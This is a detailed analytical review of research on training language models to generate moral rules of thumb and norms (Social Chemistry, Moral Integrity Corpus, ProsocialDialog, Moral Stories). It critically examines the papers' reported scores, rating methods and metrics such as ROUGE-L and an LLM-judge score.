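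Researchers still train models on the corpus. *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to teach small Llama and Mistral models to predict moral foundations and judgments, and draws the training examples from what it calls full-agreement data. This is a sensible precaution with alphas this low, but it probably also removes many of the contested cases. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* includes revised replies in some prompts and has the model identify which actions in the original had to change.

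### Training the generators

The generator has to estimate p(r | q, a), the probability of a rule r given a question q and a reply a. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, T5 and BART to do this, using the annotators' rules. Each training string contains a question, a reply and a rule, separated by markers. The marijuana exchange would appear in several strings, each with the same question and reply but a different rule.

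Unlike those for Social Chemistry's generator, these strings contain no attributes, so a user cannot request a rule about liberty. The separate classifiers can only label a rule after the generator has written it.

The researchers trained each model for one to five passes through the data and kept the version with the best BLEU score on a development set, which favored wording close to the annotators'. The sample commands in the code repository *The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC)*, by Ziems, Yu and colleagues, use the smallest GPT-2 and T5 models but the large BART model.

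### Scores that match human rules

For each kind of output, three workers rated 200 rules. They scored relevance and fluency from 1 to 5 and marked whether each rule was well-formed, with a single judgment and action. ROUGE-L, in the third column, compares each rule with the closest of the three reference rules.

| Model | Decoding | ROUGE-L | Relevance | Fluency | Well-formed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
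| GPT-2 | greedy | 33.2 | 3.64 | 4.44 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 | beam search | 51.6 | 4.03 | 4.57 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 | nucleus sampling | 36.7 | 3.66 | 4.50 | 0.87 |
| T5 | greedy | 36.1 | 3.57 | 4.29 | 0.80 |
| T5 | beam search | 52.6 | 4.02 | 4.51 | 0.86 |
| T5 | nucleus sampling | 39.6 | 3.71 | 4.33 | 0.81 |
| BART | greedy | 39.9 | 2.35 | 4.62 | 0.88 |
| BART | beam search | 39.4 | 2.44 | 4.60 | 0.88 |
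| BART | nucleus sampling | 40.6 | 2.30 | 4.67 | 0.87 |
| Human | – | – | 4.03 | 4.55 | 0.83 |

With beam search, GPT-2's rules match human rules in relevance, and T5's come within 0.01. T5 has the best similarity scores, and Ziems and colleagues call it their best model. Raters scored GPT-2 very slightly higher on all three of their measures, but with 200 rules per model, these differences are too small to be meaningful.

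BART's rules are the most fluent in the table, at 4.67, but they are about as relevant as rules drawn at random from the corpus, which scored 2.37 for relevance. Ziems and colleagues attribute BART's fluency score to GPT-2 and T5 when they write that those two models exceed human fluency by 4.67 to 4.55. GPT-2's best fluency score is 4.57, and T5's is 4.51, just below the human rules.

### What the 28 percent counts

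A model can match a person's mean rating and still be less dependable. Suppose 98 of a person's 100 rules get a 4 for relevance and two get a 5. The mean is 4.02, and every rule is usable. If 75 of a model's 100 rules get a 5, one gets a 3 and 24 get a 1, the mean is also 4.02, but about a quarter of the rules are completely irrelevant.

Ziems and colleagues report that their best T5 model writes irrelevant rules, with a relevance below 2, nearly 28 percent of the time. They do not say whether they counted single ratings or the average of a rule's three ratings, and either is hard to reconcile with the mean relevance of 4.02.

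If they counted single ratings, a rating below 2 has to be a 1. Even if every other rating were a 5, the mean could be no higher than

0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 5 = 3.88

If they counted averages, the highest possible average below 2 is 5/3, from ratings such as 1, 2 and 2. The overall mean could then be at most 4.07, so a mean of 4.02 would require nearly all the remaining rules to get a 5 from all three raters.

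The 28 percent may come from a different decoding method. T5's greedy rules have a mean rating of 3.57, so if 28 percent of their ratings were 1, the others would average a plausible 4.6. Or the 28 percent may be the share of rules that at least one rater gave a 1. The paper does not give the same figure for human rules, so the 28 percent cannot show how far T5 falls short of people. Raters may have found some human rules irrelevant too, since those rules averaged only 4.03.

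### How the researchers picked one rule out of three

Switching from greedy decoding to beam search raises ROUGE-L by 18 points for GPT-2 and 16 for T5, which is a lot for sentences of about ten words, but makes almost no difference for BART. Part of the explanation may be that, for beam search and nucleus sampling, Ziems and colleagues generated three candidate rules and kept the "highest scoring hypothesis". Neither the paper nor the instructions for the code define the score.

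The score could be the probability that the model assigns to each candidate, which is the usual meaning in beam search and which anyone could compute for a new reply. It could also be the candidate's similarity to the annotators' rules. In that case, the ROUGE-L scores would be too high, because the same rules were used to select the candidates and to evaluate them. The relevance ratings would also be too high, because raters saw only the selected candidates. A user with a new reply would have no annotators' rules to select by and should expect worse results.

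Nucleus sampling scores higher than greedy decoding for all three models, which hints at the second reading because random sampling normally moves a text away from its references. But choosing the most probable of three samples would also recover some of the similarity lost to sampling, so the scores don't show which reading is correct. The greedy results, with relevance of 3.64 for GPT-2 and 3.57 for T5, are the safer estimate because they involve no selection.

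### Writing the rule before the reply

In *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022), one model writes a rule about the user's message, and a second model uses that rule to answer. A rule about the chatbot's reply would come too late to improve that reply. The researchers wanted to stop chatbots from going along with whatever users told them. When a user wrote "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", GPT-3, BlenderBot and OPT all gave replies that condoned it.

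The researchers built a corpus of 58,000 conversations to train on. They took opening situations from Social Chemistry and two other corpora, and used GPT-3 to write the lines of the speaker with the bad idea, partly to spare people from writing offensive text. Crowd workers wrote the other speaker's responses. For each response, they chose one or two rules from a list or wrote their own, then wrote feedback based on them. For some openings, the rules on the list came from Social Chemistry's generator, so a few machine-written rules may have entered the new corpus as human choices.

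Three other workers labelled each of GPT-3's messages as casual, needing caution or needing human intervention, for instance in a medical emergency. One vote for intervention was enough to assign that label. Alpha for these labels was 0.49, higher than for any label in the Moral Integrity Corpus.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned a T5 model, which they call Canary, to generate a safety label s and one or more rules r from the conversation so far, c:

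p(s, r | c)

For a prank emergency call, Canary learns to output the token for "needs caution" followed by the rule "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun". For casual messages, it learns to output only the label. Ziems and colleagues' generators have no label-only option, so they write a rule for every reply, even a reply about horror films.

Earlier training on other moral corpora helped Canary more with labels than with rules. A T5 model trained only on the new conversations assigned the right safety label 73.4 percent of the time. Training it first on the Moral Integrity Corpus raised this to 74.0 percent, and training it first on Delphi's much larger collection of judgments raised it to 77.1 percent. BLEU scores for the rules stayed between 16.1 and 16.5.

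Kim and colleagues inserted the rules into the second model's prompt, with a line that Speaker 2 "is trying to gently explain" the rule. They tested this on 600 conversations that Canary had not labelled casual. Judges preferred replies generated with the rules two to three times as often as replies generated without them, both overall and for encouraging good conduct. This held for GPT-3 and for Instruct GPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 with Canary's rules did about as well overall as Instruct GPT-3 without them.

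The content of the rule matters, so the prompt's instruction to explain something gently probably doesn't account for all of its benefit. Judges preferred GPT-3's replies with Canary's rules in 55.7 percent of cases, and its replies with irrelevant or random rules in 28.4 percent. They rated only the replies, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how relevant Canary's rules are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some are irrelevant and that Canary sometimes flags harmless messages.

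They also trained a single model, Prost, to write a rule and then a reply. Judges preferred it overall to a version that wrote only the reply, by 29.6 to 21.9 percent, with the rest ties. This gain is much smaller than the one from Canary's rules, probably because both versions of Prost had already learned from the workers' feedback. Keeping the rule writer separate also lets developers update it when norms change without retraining the chatbot.

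### Whose authority a generated rule has

When a chatbot uses a rule to correct someone, the rule no longer merely describes what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) raised this problem about Delphi, which was trained on Social Chemistry, Moral Stories and other corpora. *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, presents it as a system for predicting people's ethical judgments. Talat and colleagues reply that a model which judges new cases is prescriptive whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgment ranks some actions above others. A model that reduces people's conflicting answers to one judgment favors some answers over others, whereas a survey can report the disagreement.

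They also reject the idea that a crowd's average opinion can justify the judgment. Averaging many people's guesses of an ox's weight works because the ox has a true weight to compare them with. Moral opinion has no such check, and the majority in parts of Europe holds prejudices against Roma people that a model could learn. Accountability is also a problem, because crowd workers can answer for their own judgments, but a model recombines those into new judgments that none of the workers made. Nobody can argue with the model as they could with a person. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), by Talat and colleagues, extends the criticism from Delphi to the whole task of generating moral judgments.

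Ziems and colleagues answer that their rules describe moral assumptions latent in language models. They add that the consensus and severity labels make the subjectivity explicit, and that human experts should handle any moderation based on the rules.

The marijuana example does not fit the first part of this answer well. "Breaking the law is wrong" is an assumption of someone who objects to the reply, and cannot easily be an assumption behind a reply that cheerfully admits to breaking the law. Elsewhere in the paper, Ziems and colleagues describe the rules more carefully, as explaining how some people could judge what a chatbot writes. That description covers both cases, and the experiments support it better, since the generators learned from annotators' reactions and nobody examined how the chatbots produced their replies.

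The labels offer limited protection, because annotators agreed least on two of them, consensus and severity. A better safeguard is to show several rules for each case. Readers who see all four rules about marijuana can tell that people disagree, whereas Delphi would give them one judgment. But beam search, the best-scoring setting, produced a single rule and favors the most probable one, so a minority's rule may never appear where annotators were divided.

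Having experts moderate the rules does address the accountability concern, because someone identifiable then decides which rules count. Canary skips this step, so its rules go straight into the prompt and the user receives them as advice. One of the corpus's human-written examples shows how this can go wrong. A user wants to cut ties with relatives who cut her off after an abortion. The workers' rules include "You should try to reconcile family differences", and the response adds that family should always be there for one another. Many people would accept that rule in general but still consider it poor advice for her.

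Kim and colleagues agree with Talat and colleagues that the wisdom of the crowd is not the same as moral correctness. They published the individual safety labels to preserve disagreement, and they warn that their workers were mostly white and liberal-leaning. They leave to future research what happens when a chatbot guides people by rules that conflict with their own values.

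## How does a model infer a norm from two contrasting actions?

The generators described so far receive one action, such as a punch or a chatbot's reply, and write a rule about it. Many rules fit a single action, and the input rarely shows which feature of the action matters. Moral Stories instead gives the model two actions to compare. Each of its 12,000 stories describes two ways for the same person to reach the same goal, one that follows a norm (the corpus's term for a rule of thumb) and one that breaks it. The model has to infer the norm from the difference between the two actions.

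### A story in seven sentences

Every story has the same seven parts. Emelin and colleagues include the following one, slightly shortened here, among their examples.

| Part | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Norm | You should be more respectful to women. |
| Situation | Tom prints a page at the office while doing the end-of-month accounts. |
| Intention | Tom wants the page on his desk. |
| Normative action | Tom asks his assistant, Linda, whether she could please do him a huge favor and get the page. |
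| Normative consequence | Linda understands that he is busy and feels helpful and respected. |
| Divergent action | Tom says, "Hey hon, run and get that page off the printer", and wants it "right this instant". |
| Divergent consequence | Linda feels insulted, and Tom's tone upsets the people nearby. |

"Situation" here means only the sentence that sets the scene, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere. In the experiments on norms, the situation and the intention together form the context.

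The first version of the paper called the two actions "moral" and "immoral". The published 2021 version calls them "normative" and "divergent", which is more accurate because the labels only indicate whether an action follows the story's norm. In another story, the "immoral" action is driving to work in a large SUV. That breaks a norm against carbon emissions, but many people would hesitate to call it immoral.

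### How workers turned norms into stories

For Social Chemistry, workers read a situation and wrote rules for it. Emelin and colleagues reversed the order by showing each worker three of Social Chemistry's norms and having them pick one and write a story around it. Each story therefore has one intended norm, even if other norms fit it equally well.

The writing instructions limited what could differ between the two actions. Both had to achieve the same intention, so a difference in intention can't explain why one action is acceptable and the other isn't. The intention also could not overlap with the norm. If the norm was about tipping, the intention could be to pay for a meal, but it could not be to leave a tip. Any new facts about the scene had to go into the situation, which both actions share. Workers also had to avoid morally charged words where they could, such as "assault" in a divergent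 action or "politely" in a normative one.

The story writers were not allowed to make one action the simple negation of the other. This makes the stories more natural, but it also means that the two actions usually differ in several ways. For example, in his second request Tom drops the "please", adds "hon" and demands that Linda hurry.

About 130 workers, nearly all in the United States, contributed to the final corpus. They wrote about 14,000 stories, and experienced workers then checked one another's stories and removed about 2,000. The instructions mentioned that it was easier to write good stories about general norms, which may have made broad norms more common in the corpus.

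### Holding out the most isolated norms

If a model trains on "It's rude to insult your friends", it can easily produce the right norm for a test story about insulting a friend. Emelin and colleagues wanted to test it on less familiar norms. They first converted each norm into a list of numbers using Sentence-BERT, a model that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm then merged similar norms step by step until 1,000 clusters remained, with about 12 norms in each.

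The researchers averaged the lists in each cluster to get its centroid, then measured how far this was from the nearest other centroid:

isolation = 1 − cos(angle between the two centroids)

Stories from the most isolated clusters went into the test set and the development set, which each have 1,000 stories. The remaining 10,000 became the training set. Average isolation is 0.05 in the training set, 0.10 in the development set and 0.16 in the test set.

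An isolation of 0.16 is still fairly low. It means that the cosine between a cluster's centroid and the nearest other centroid is 0.84, where 1 means they point in the same direction and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The split therefore keeps close paraphrases of the test norms out of training, but probably not whole areas of morality. A model that never trained on the norm about respecting women may still have trained on dozens about respecting parents, teachers or coworkers.

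### From the two actions back to the norm

For norm generation, the model receives the story without its norm and has to supply it. Write a⁺ for the normative action, a⁻ for the divergent one, c⁺ and c⁻ for their consequences, s for the situation and i for the intention. Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned models to estimate the probability of the norm n from three different inputs:

- actions only: p(n | a⁺, a⁻)
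- actions and context: p(n | s, i, a⁺, a⁻)
- actions, context and consequences: p(n | s, i, a⁺, c⁺, a⁻, c⁻)

Special markers in the input label one action as normative and the other as divergent. The model therefore only has to find a norm that explains these labels, without judging the actions itself.

The comparison rules out many norms that would fit a single action. A model that saw only Tom's curt order could reasonably write "You should fetch your own printouts" or "It's wrong to make an assistant run errands". But both norms would also make the polite request wrong, so neither can explain why only that one is acceptable.

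To make this precise, let J(n, a) be +1 if norm n favors action a, −1 if it counts against the action, and 0 if it has no bearing on it. A norm can explain the contrast only if

J(n, a⁺) > J(n, a⁻)

This test excludes norms irrelevant to both actions, norms that apply equally to both, and norms that favor the wrong one. The next table applies it to the worker's norm, two invented alternatives, and the norms that T5 generated for Tom's story. The predicted consequences in the fourth row come from a method described below.

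| Norm | Origin | Polite request | Curt order | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is wrong to betray your family by doing things for others. | T5, actions only | 0 | 0 | no |
| You shouldn't expect your boss to do things for you. | T5, with context | 0 | 0 | no |
| You shouldn't ask someone to get something for you. | T5, with real consequences | −1 | −1 | no |
| It's rude to sabotage the office. | T5, with predicted consequences | 0 | 0 | no |
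| You should be more respectful to women. | worker | +1 | −1 | yes |
| You should say "please" when you ask for a favor. | invented | +1 | −1 | yes |
| It's rude to call a coworker "hon". | invented | 0 | −1 | yes |

None of T5's four norms explains the contrast between the two actions. Emelin and colleagues mark the third as relevant, perhaps because it is on topic, but Tom asks Linda to get the page in both versions.

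T5 did better on a story in which the US president wants to lessen the punishment of a man imprisoned for possessing marijuana. In the normative version he pardons the man, and in the divergent version he shortens the sentence by three months. From the actions alone, T5 wrote "It's wrong to shorten someone's sentence", which would make both actions wrong. With the context, it wrote "You should never pardon someone", which is the reverse of the intended norm. It wrote an acceptable norm, "It is good to pardon people", only when it also had the consequences.

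### Wrong norms that still fit

Any norm about something that differs between the two actions can pass the test. In Tom's story, that includes norms about saying "please", pet names, rushing people and manners towards subordinates. The worker's own norm is no better supported than these. Linda is a woman in both versions, so the comparison can't show whether her sex matters. The word "hon" is a hint that it does, but "You should speak politely to your employees" explains the contrast just as well. A writer would need another pair of actions, in which Tom speaks to a male assistant, to separate the two norms.

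A single pair of actions also doesn't determine how general the norm should be. "It's rude to order Linda to the printer" and "You should be nice" both favor the polite request, but the first is too narrow and the second too vague. Zhang and colleagues reused the 1,000 test stories in 2026 and used their prompt to address this problem, instructing the model not to restate an action or fall back on a maxim like "be good".

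In principle, thousands of different stories could teach a model which kinds of difference usually matter. For example, names change from story to story without affecting the norm. But a model may not learn this from contrasting pairs. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, edited stories so that the correct label flipped, sometimes by changing only three to five words. The accuracy of a classifier trained on Moral Stories fell from 99.8 percent to as low as 51 percent. The classifier labeled actions rather than generating norms, but a generator could depend on similarly superficial cues.

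### How often T5 found a relevant norm

Emelin and colleagues compared T5, BART and GPT-2 XL on automatic scores, then had people rate the norms from the best model, T5. The raters were workers who had each contributed at least 25 good stories. Three of them rated each norm from 1 to 5 on how adequately it explained the contrast between the actions, using the same 200 test stories each time. A norm counted as relevant if it scored at least 4. The last column shows how often all three raters agreed on whether a norm was relevant.

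| Input to T5 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Relevance | Raters unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | 3.02 | 23.01 | 0.71 | 54% |
| Actions and context | 4.08 | 24.75 | 0.69 | 48% |
| Actions, context and real consequences | 4.27 | 24.84 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Actions, context and predicted consequences | 4.36 | 24.96 | 0.74 | 47% |
| Human norm | – | – | 0.99 | 42% |

Even with the best input, about a quarter of T5's norms fail to explain the contrast, compared with almost none of the human norms. The difference is 50 of the 200 stories, far too many to be chance. Raters found at least 96 percent of T5's norms coherent, so fluency isn't the problem. T5 also tended to write more generic norms than people did.

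The 0.99 for human norms needs some care, however. The raters were unanimous on only 42 percent of those norms, so for the other 58 percent, at least one of the three gave less than a 4. The share of individual ratings that were 4 or higher can therefore have been at most

0.42 + 0.58 × 2/3 ≈ 0.81

The higher figure is possible because the researchers averaged the three ratings. A norm rated 5, 4 and 3 averages 4 and counts as relevant, even though one rater was unsure. People's norms clearly did better than T5's, but a single reader would have endorsed fewer of them than the higher figure suggests.

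The differences between T5's inputs are much less certain. The gap between 0.69 and 0.74 is ten stories out of 200, which chance could easily produce, especially since T5 generated text by random sampling.

The automatic scores, which cover all 1,000 test stories, also show a different pattern. Adding context raised BLEU by 1.06 points, and adding consequences raised it by only another 0.19. The context probably contains words that the worker's norm also uses, which increases the overlap without making the generated norm a better explanation. But for BART, most of the improvement came from the consequences, and GPT-2's scores barely changed with either. So there is some evidence that consequences help, but not enough to say how much.

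### Why consequences might help when context did not

Emelin and colleagues suggest that consequences refer back to parts of the actions and so point the model to the properties that matter. Another of their stories shows how this could work. Kent's children are playing in the backyard, and he wants to make it more secure. In the normative version he installs cameras to look for intruders, and in the divergent version he installs an electric fence to keep them out.

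Neither action mentions the children. A model that saw only the actions could reasonably write "It's wrong to injure trespassers", which separates them because the fence could hurt an intruder and the cameras could not. In the consequences, the children feel safer with the cameras, and one of them gets a shock with the fence. Once the model sees these consequences, the worker's norm, "It's responsible to keep children safe", is the obvious candidate. The norm about trespassers still separates the actions, but it has nothing to do with what happened.

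Consequences add information about who benefited or suffered, and in what way. They are usually pleasant after a normative action and unpleasant after a divergent one, but this pattern alone can't account for any benefit from including them, because the input already identifies which action is which.

Both actions share the same context, so the context could not add a difference of this kind. The intention was especially unlikely to help because the instructions kept it separate from the norm. The extra sentences may even have given T5 more irrelevant material to write about.

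Still, some stories make no sense without their context. In one, James buys a salad for lunch in the normative version and an Indian curry in the divergent version. The actions alone might suggest a norm about healthy eating. But in the story's situation, he works close to others in an open-plan office, and the actual norm is about respecting people at work. Context should have helped with stories like this, so the flat average may combine gains on some stories with losses on others.

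The real consequences could also give T5 hints about the norm that an ordinary description of events would not. The workers who wrote them knew the norm, and their instructions required the consequences to reflect whether each action followed it. In the pardon story, for example, the consequence says that the man gets to live "a free life", and the worker's norm is "It is heroic to set someone free".

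### Predicting the consequences first

Someone who wants a norm before anyone has acted has no real consequences to give the model. Emelin and colleagues therefore had other models predict them. They call the general approach a chain of experts, because each model does one task and passes its output to the next. For norms, the chain has three steps:

1. For each action, a T5 model trained to write consequences samples ten of them.
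2. A classifier estimates the probability that each consequence is plausible for its action, and the chain keeps the highest-scoring one.
3. The T5 norm generator receives the situation, the intention, both actions and the two selected consequences, and writes the norm.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model often used to label text. The researchers created implausible training examples by swapping the two consequences within a story. The classifier therefore learned to match consequences to two contrasting actions, and it did so correctly 95 percent of the time when given context. This suits the task well, because a consequence that could follow either action would not help a model infer the norm.

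Ranking also removes some implausible predictions. In a story where Joe stays home during his father's funeral, the consequence model on its own predicted that the father would be sad Joe missed it. After sampling and ranking, the prediction was that Joe regrets not going and feels a void in his life. Across 200 test cases, ranking raised the share of plausible consequences from 77 to 84 percent. The improvement was larger for divergent actions, from 68 to 80 percent.

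T5's norms were relevant 74 percent of the time, whether it was given predicted consequences or real ones. Emelin and colleagues conclude that anticipating outcomes is an effective way to discover norms. If the prediction uses only the context and the actions, it can't add facts that the norm generator lacks. The benefit would have to come from spelling out what the actions imply, for instance that an electric fence in a yard where children play could shock a child.

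But the consequence model and the classifier may have seen the norm that T5 was supposed to infer. According to the paper's description of their inputs, both were trained with the story's norm included, and the paper doesn't mention removing it when they became part of the norm chain. If it stayed in, the predicted consequences could have given T5 hints of the norm. If the researchers did remove it, the two models had to work with inputs unlike those they had trained on, and matching the real consequences would be more impressive. Either way, the chain beat actions and context alone by ten stories out of 200, so its advantage is uncertain. A convincing test would train the consequence model and the classifier without norms and rate the results on many more stories.

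## How can the quality of a generated rule be measured?

A researcher can score a generated rule by comparing it with a reference rule, by having people rate it, or by having a language model rate it. Each method can give a bad rule a high score, but for different reasons.

### Word overlap and reversed meanings

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order, allowing other words in between. If the generated rule has m words, the reference has n and the shared series has L, the score is

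F1 = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference is "It is not OK to hit a friend" and a model writes "It is OK to hit a friend". All seven generated words occur in the reference in the same order, so the score is 14/15, or about 0.93. An accurate paraphrase, "You should never strike someone close to you", shares only "to" with the reference and scores 2/16, or about 0.13. For comparison, the best generator for the Moral Integrity Corpus averaged 0.53.

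BLEU gives the reversed rule about 0.61, more than twice the best generator's 0.25. BERTScore can match "strike" with "hit", but it doesn't treat "not" specially. Every word of the reversed rule has a close counterpart in the reference, so its BERTScore stays high.

Rules of thumb are especially vulnerable to this problem because they are short and their judgment often depends on a single word. Changing "rude" to "fine" in a ten-word rule reverses the judgment but leaves the other nine words unchanged.

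A similar problem occurs in real output, where ROUGE-L can score an inappropriate norm above an appropriate one. In the story about the president and the prisoner, the worker's norm is "It is heroic to set someone free". Emelin and colleagues mark the generated norm "It's good to forgive people for wrongdoing" as appropriate and "It's wrong to shorten someone's sentence" as inappropriate. ROUGE-L treats "It's" as two words, so the appropriate norm shares "it" and "to" with the worker's norm and scores 0.27. The inappropriate one also shares "someone" and scores 0.40.

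Overlap metrics can also differ from human ratings of whole models. When both models use greedy decoding in Ziems and colleagues' results, BART beats GPT-2 on ROUGE-L, BLEU (15.4 to 11.3) and BERTScore (91.5 to 90.9), but raters found BART's rules no more relevant than random ones.

BART's low relevance rating is odd enough to suggest a mistake, because rules that overlap this much with the annotators' rules for the same conversation should be more relevant. Its relevance is at the random level while its fluency is high, as would happen if raters had seen its rules next to the wrong conversations. The paper doesn't report any such error, so the disagreement between the ratings and the overlap metrics may be real, but the possibility of an error makes it weaker evidence against those metrics.

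### What a random rule scores

A score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. Ziems and colleagues provided one by drawing a random rule from the training data for each test conversation. They also used Sentence-BERT to find the most similar training conversation and copied one of its rules. The table compares the scores of both methods with the highest score any generator reached on each measure.

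| Measure | Random rule | Copied rule | Best generator | Human rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | 26.2 | 33.1 | 52.6 | – |
| BLEU | 8.5 | 11.8 | 24.9 | – |
| BERTScore | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | – |
| Well-formed | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.57 | 4.67 | 4.55 |
| Relevance (1–5) | 2.37 | 3.65 | 4.03 | 4.03 |

The best generator gets a BERTScore of 93.5, but a random rule gets 89.6. The generator covers only 3.9 of the 10.4 points between the random rule and 100, or 38 percent. Its ROUGE-L score is much lower, at 52.6, but it covers a similar share (36 percent) of the distance from the random rule to 100.

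Well-formedness and fluency scores can identify a model that produces broken sentences, but they barely distinguish a random rule from one that a person wrote for the case. A model that returned any rule from the corpus, regardless of the conversation, would score about as well as a person.

Relevance scores separate random rules from human ones, but the usable range is only from 2.37 (random) to 4.03 (human). Retrieval, which copies existing rules instead of generating new ones, scores 77 percent of the way up that range, matching GPT-2's greedy output (3.64) and slightly beating T5's (3.57). On relevance, it is clearly inferior only to beam search, where Ziems and colleagues also chose among three candidates by an undefined score, although they call retrieval inferior to their generators. Retrieval is weaker on Social Chemistry, where copied rules scored 2.00 out of 3 for relevance and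 GPT-2 XL reached 2.65 with imposed attributes.

Floors also change the picture of how well Social Chemistry's generator follows attributes. The next table uses Forbes and colleagues' results with imposed attributes. The last column shows how much of the distance between the random score and a perfect 1 the model covers:

share of possible gain = (score − random score) / (1 − random score)

| Attribute | Random | GPT-2 XL | Share of possible gain |
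| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category | 0.59 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Moral foundations | 0.75 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Expected agreement with rule | 0.41 | 0.38 | −5% |
| Social judgment | 0.27 | 0.51 | 33% |
| Cultural pressure | 0.21 | 0.42 | 27% |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0% |
| Taking action | 0.01 | 0.28 | 27% |

A random rule scores 0.75 for moral foundations, so GPT-2 XL's 0.79 is less impressive than it looks. The random score is probably so high because most foundations don't apply to most rules. Care applies to about 45 percent of the labelled rules and sanctity to 7 percent. Two unrelated rules therefore have the same label for care about 51 percent of the time (0.45² + 0.55²) and the same label for sanctity 87 percent of the time. If the score counts a match when a foundation is absent from both rules, a generator can score well without following the request at all.

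GPT-2 XL gets its lowest score, 0.28, on whether the action is taking place. But random text scores almost zero on this attribute, so the model shows about as much control over it as over cultural pressure.

People may not label expected agreement consistently enough for their ratings to show whether a generator followed the label. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* calculated how consistently 50 workers had estimated how many people would agree with each of 400 rules. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.032, so the workers agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

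### Three questions for raters

All three corpora come with human ratings of how well generated rules fit, but the raters answered different questions.

| Study | Question | Score | Random rule | Best generator | Human rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbes and colleagues | Does the rule apply to the situation? | mean, 1–3 | 1.20 | 2.77 | – |
| Ziems and colleagues | If the rule is true, how well does it apply to this reply to this question? | mean, 1–5 | 2.37 | 4.03 | 4.03 |
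| Emelin and colleagues | Does the norm explain why one action is appropriate and the other is not? | share with a mean of at least 4 out of 5 | – | 0.74 | 0.99 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the best generators would score 0.89, 0.76 and 0.74. Social Chemistry's generator has the highest score, but this doesn't show that it is the best, because its raters had only three grades to choose from and nobody rated human rules on the same scale. It's therefore unclear how close its original score of 2.77 comes to human quality. Moral Stories instead lacks ratings of random norms.

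It is also easier for a rule to be relevant than to explain a judgment. "It's wrong to shorten someone's sentence" clearly applies to a president who takes three months off a prison term, so it could get a high relevance rating. But it doesn't explain why a full pardon is better, since a pardon shortens the sentence even more.

Telling raters to assume that a rule is true keeps their own moral views out of the score, but it also lets bad rules score well. If a chatbot described punching a friend, the rule "It is OK to hit a friend" would apply perfectly, so a reversed rule can get a high relevance rating, just as it can get a high ROUGE-L score. The question about contrasting actions is better for detecting reversed rules, because they support the wrong action.

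The way researchers combine ratings matters too. Suppose three raters give one norm 4, 4 and 3 (a mean of 3.67) and another 5, 5 and 2 (a mean of 4). Ziems and colleagues' method would treat the norms as nearly equal, while Emelin and colleagues' cutoff would reject one and accept the other, even though two of the three raters accepted each.

None of the three questions is directly about whether a rule is specific enough. Emelin and colleagues come closest with an automatic measure of diversity, the share of distinct word sequences across all the norms a model writes. T5 scored 0.45 or 0.46 depending on its input, and people scored 0.56. T5 therefore repeats itself more from case to case than people do, but the measure can't identify which norms are too vague.

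### Several valid rules per case

A reference rule is usually only one of several rules that fit a situation. In the punching case, "People should not steal from others" gets a ROUGE-L score of zero against "It is unacceptable to injure a person", although people wrote both rules for the same situation.

Ziems and colleagues score each generated rule against the closest of three reference rules. This helps when the model picks a topic that at least one annotator also chose, but it probably also raises the scores of random rules, since they too have three chances to match.

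The best match may not be a meaningful one. Suppose a model writes "It's bad to try recreational drugs" for the chatbot that smokes marijuana. The rule scores 0.43 against "It is bad to use harmful substances", which supports it, and 0.86 against "It's okay to try recreational drugs", which contradicts it. Only the higher score counts, so this reasonable rule gets its high score from the annotator who disagrees with it.

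The best match also can't show whether a model represents different views. If two annotators write about harm and one about liberty, a model that always writes about harm can get full marks. To detect the missing view, researchers would have to generate several rules per case and count how many of the annotators' rules match at least one generated rule.

### Scoring by a language model

A language model can compare the meanings of two rules instead of their words. In NormScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with NormCraft, GPT-5.6-Luna receives the scenario, the reference norm and the generated norm. It gives four ratings, each a whole number from 0 to 4:

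- **Normative fidelity:** whether the generated norm keeps the reference's actors, action, direction and important conditions
- **Relevance:** whether it applies to the scenario
- **Completeness:** whether it keeps qualifications and exceptions without becoming too general or adding unsupported details
- **Overall alignment:** a separate judgment of the norm as a whole

NormScore is the overall rating divided by 4, not an average of the other ratings. The instructions tell the model to ignore shared wording, style, fluency and length. The next table summarizes the overall scale, with examples of how it might apply if the reference were "It is not OK to hit a friend".

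| Rating | Meaning | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | same norm, with its important qualifications | You should never strike a friend. |
| 3 | same norm, with a minor omission or slight overgeneralization | It is not OK to hit people. |
| 2 | partly the same, but an important element is missing or different | It is not OK to hit a friend who has apologized. |
| 1 | same broad topic, but a different norm | It is bad to betray a friend. |
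| 0 | unrelated or contradictory | It is OK to hit a friend. |

This scale corrects the worst failure of word overlap, since the reversed rule should now get 0 and the paraphrase 4. But the score still depends on the reference. "It is bad to betray a friend" is one of the human rules for the punching case, yet here it would get a NormScore of only 0.25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their references may leave out valid alternatives. Moral Stories supplies only one norm per story, so a valid rule is more likely to score low there than with three references.

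Zhang and colleagues validated two other measures from the same judge against people, but not NormScore. Both measures score the answer a chatbot gives after receiving the generated norm. Coverage is whether the answer contains any claim that matches the reference, and the other measure is the share of its claims that match. Two annotators scored 200 answers to questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark on cultural norms. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On coverage, kappa was 0.67 and 0.71 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.68 between the two annotators.

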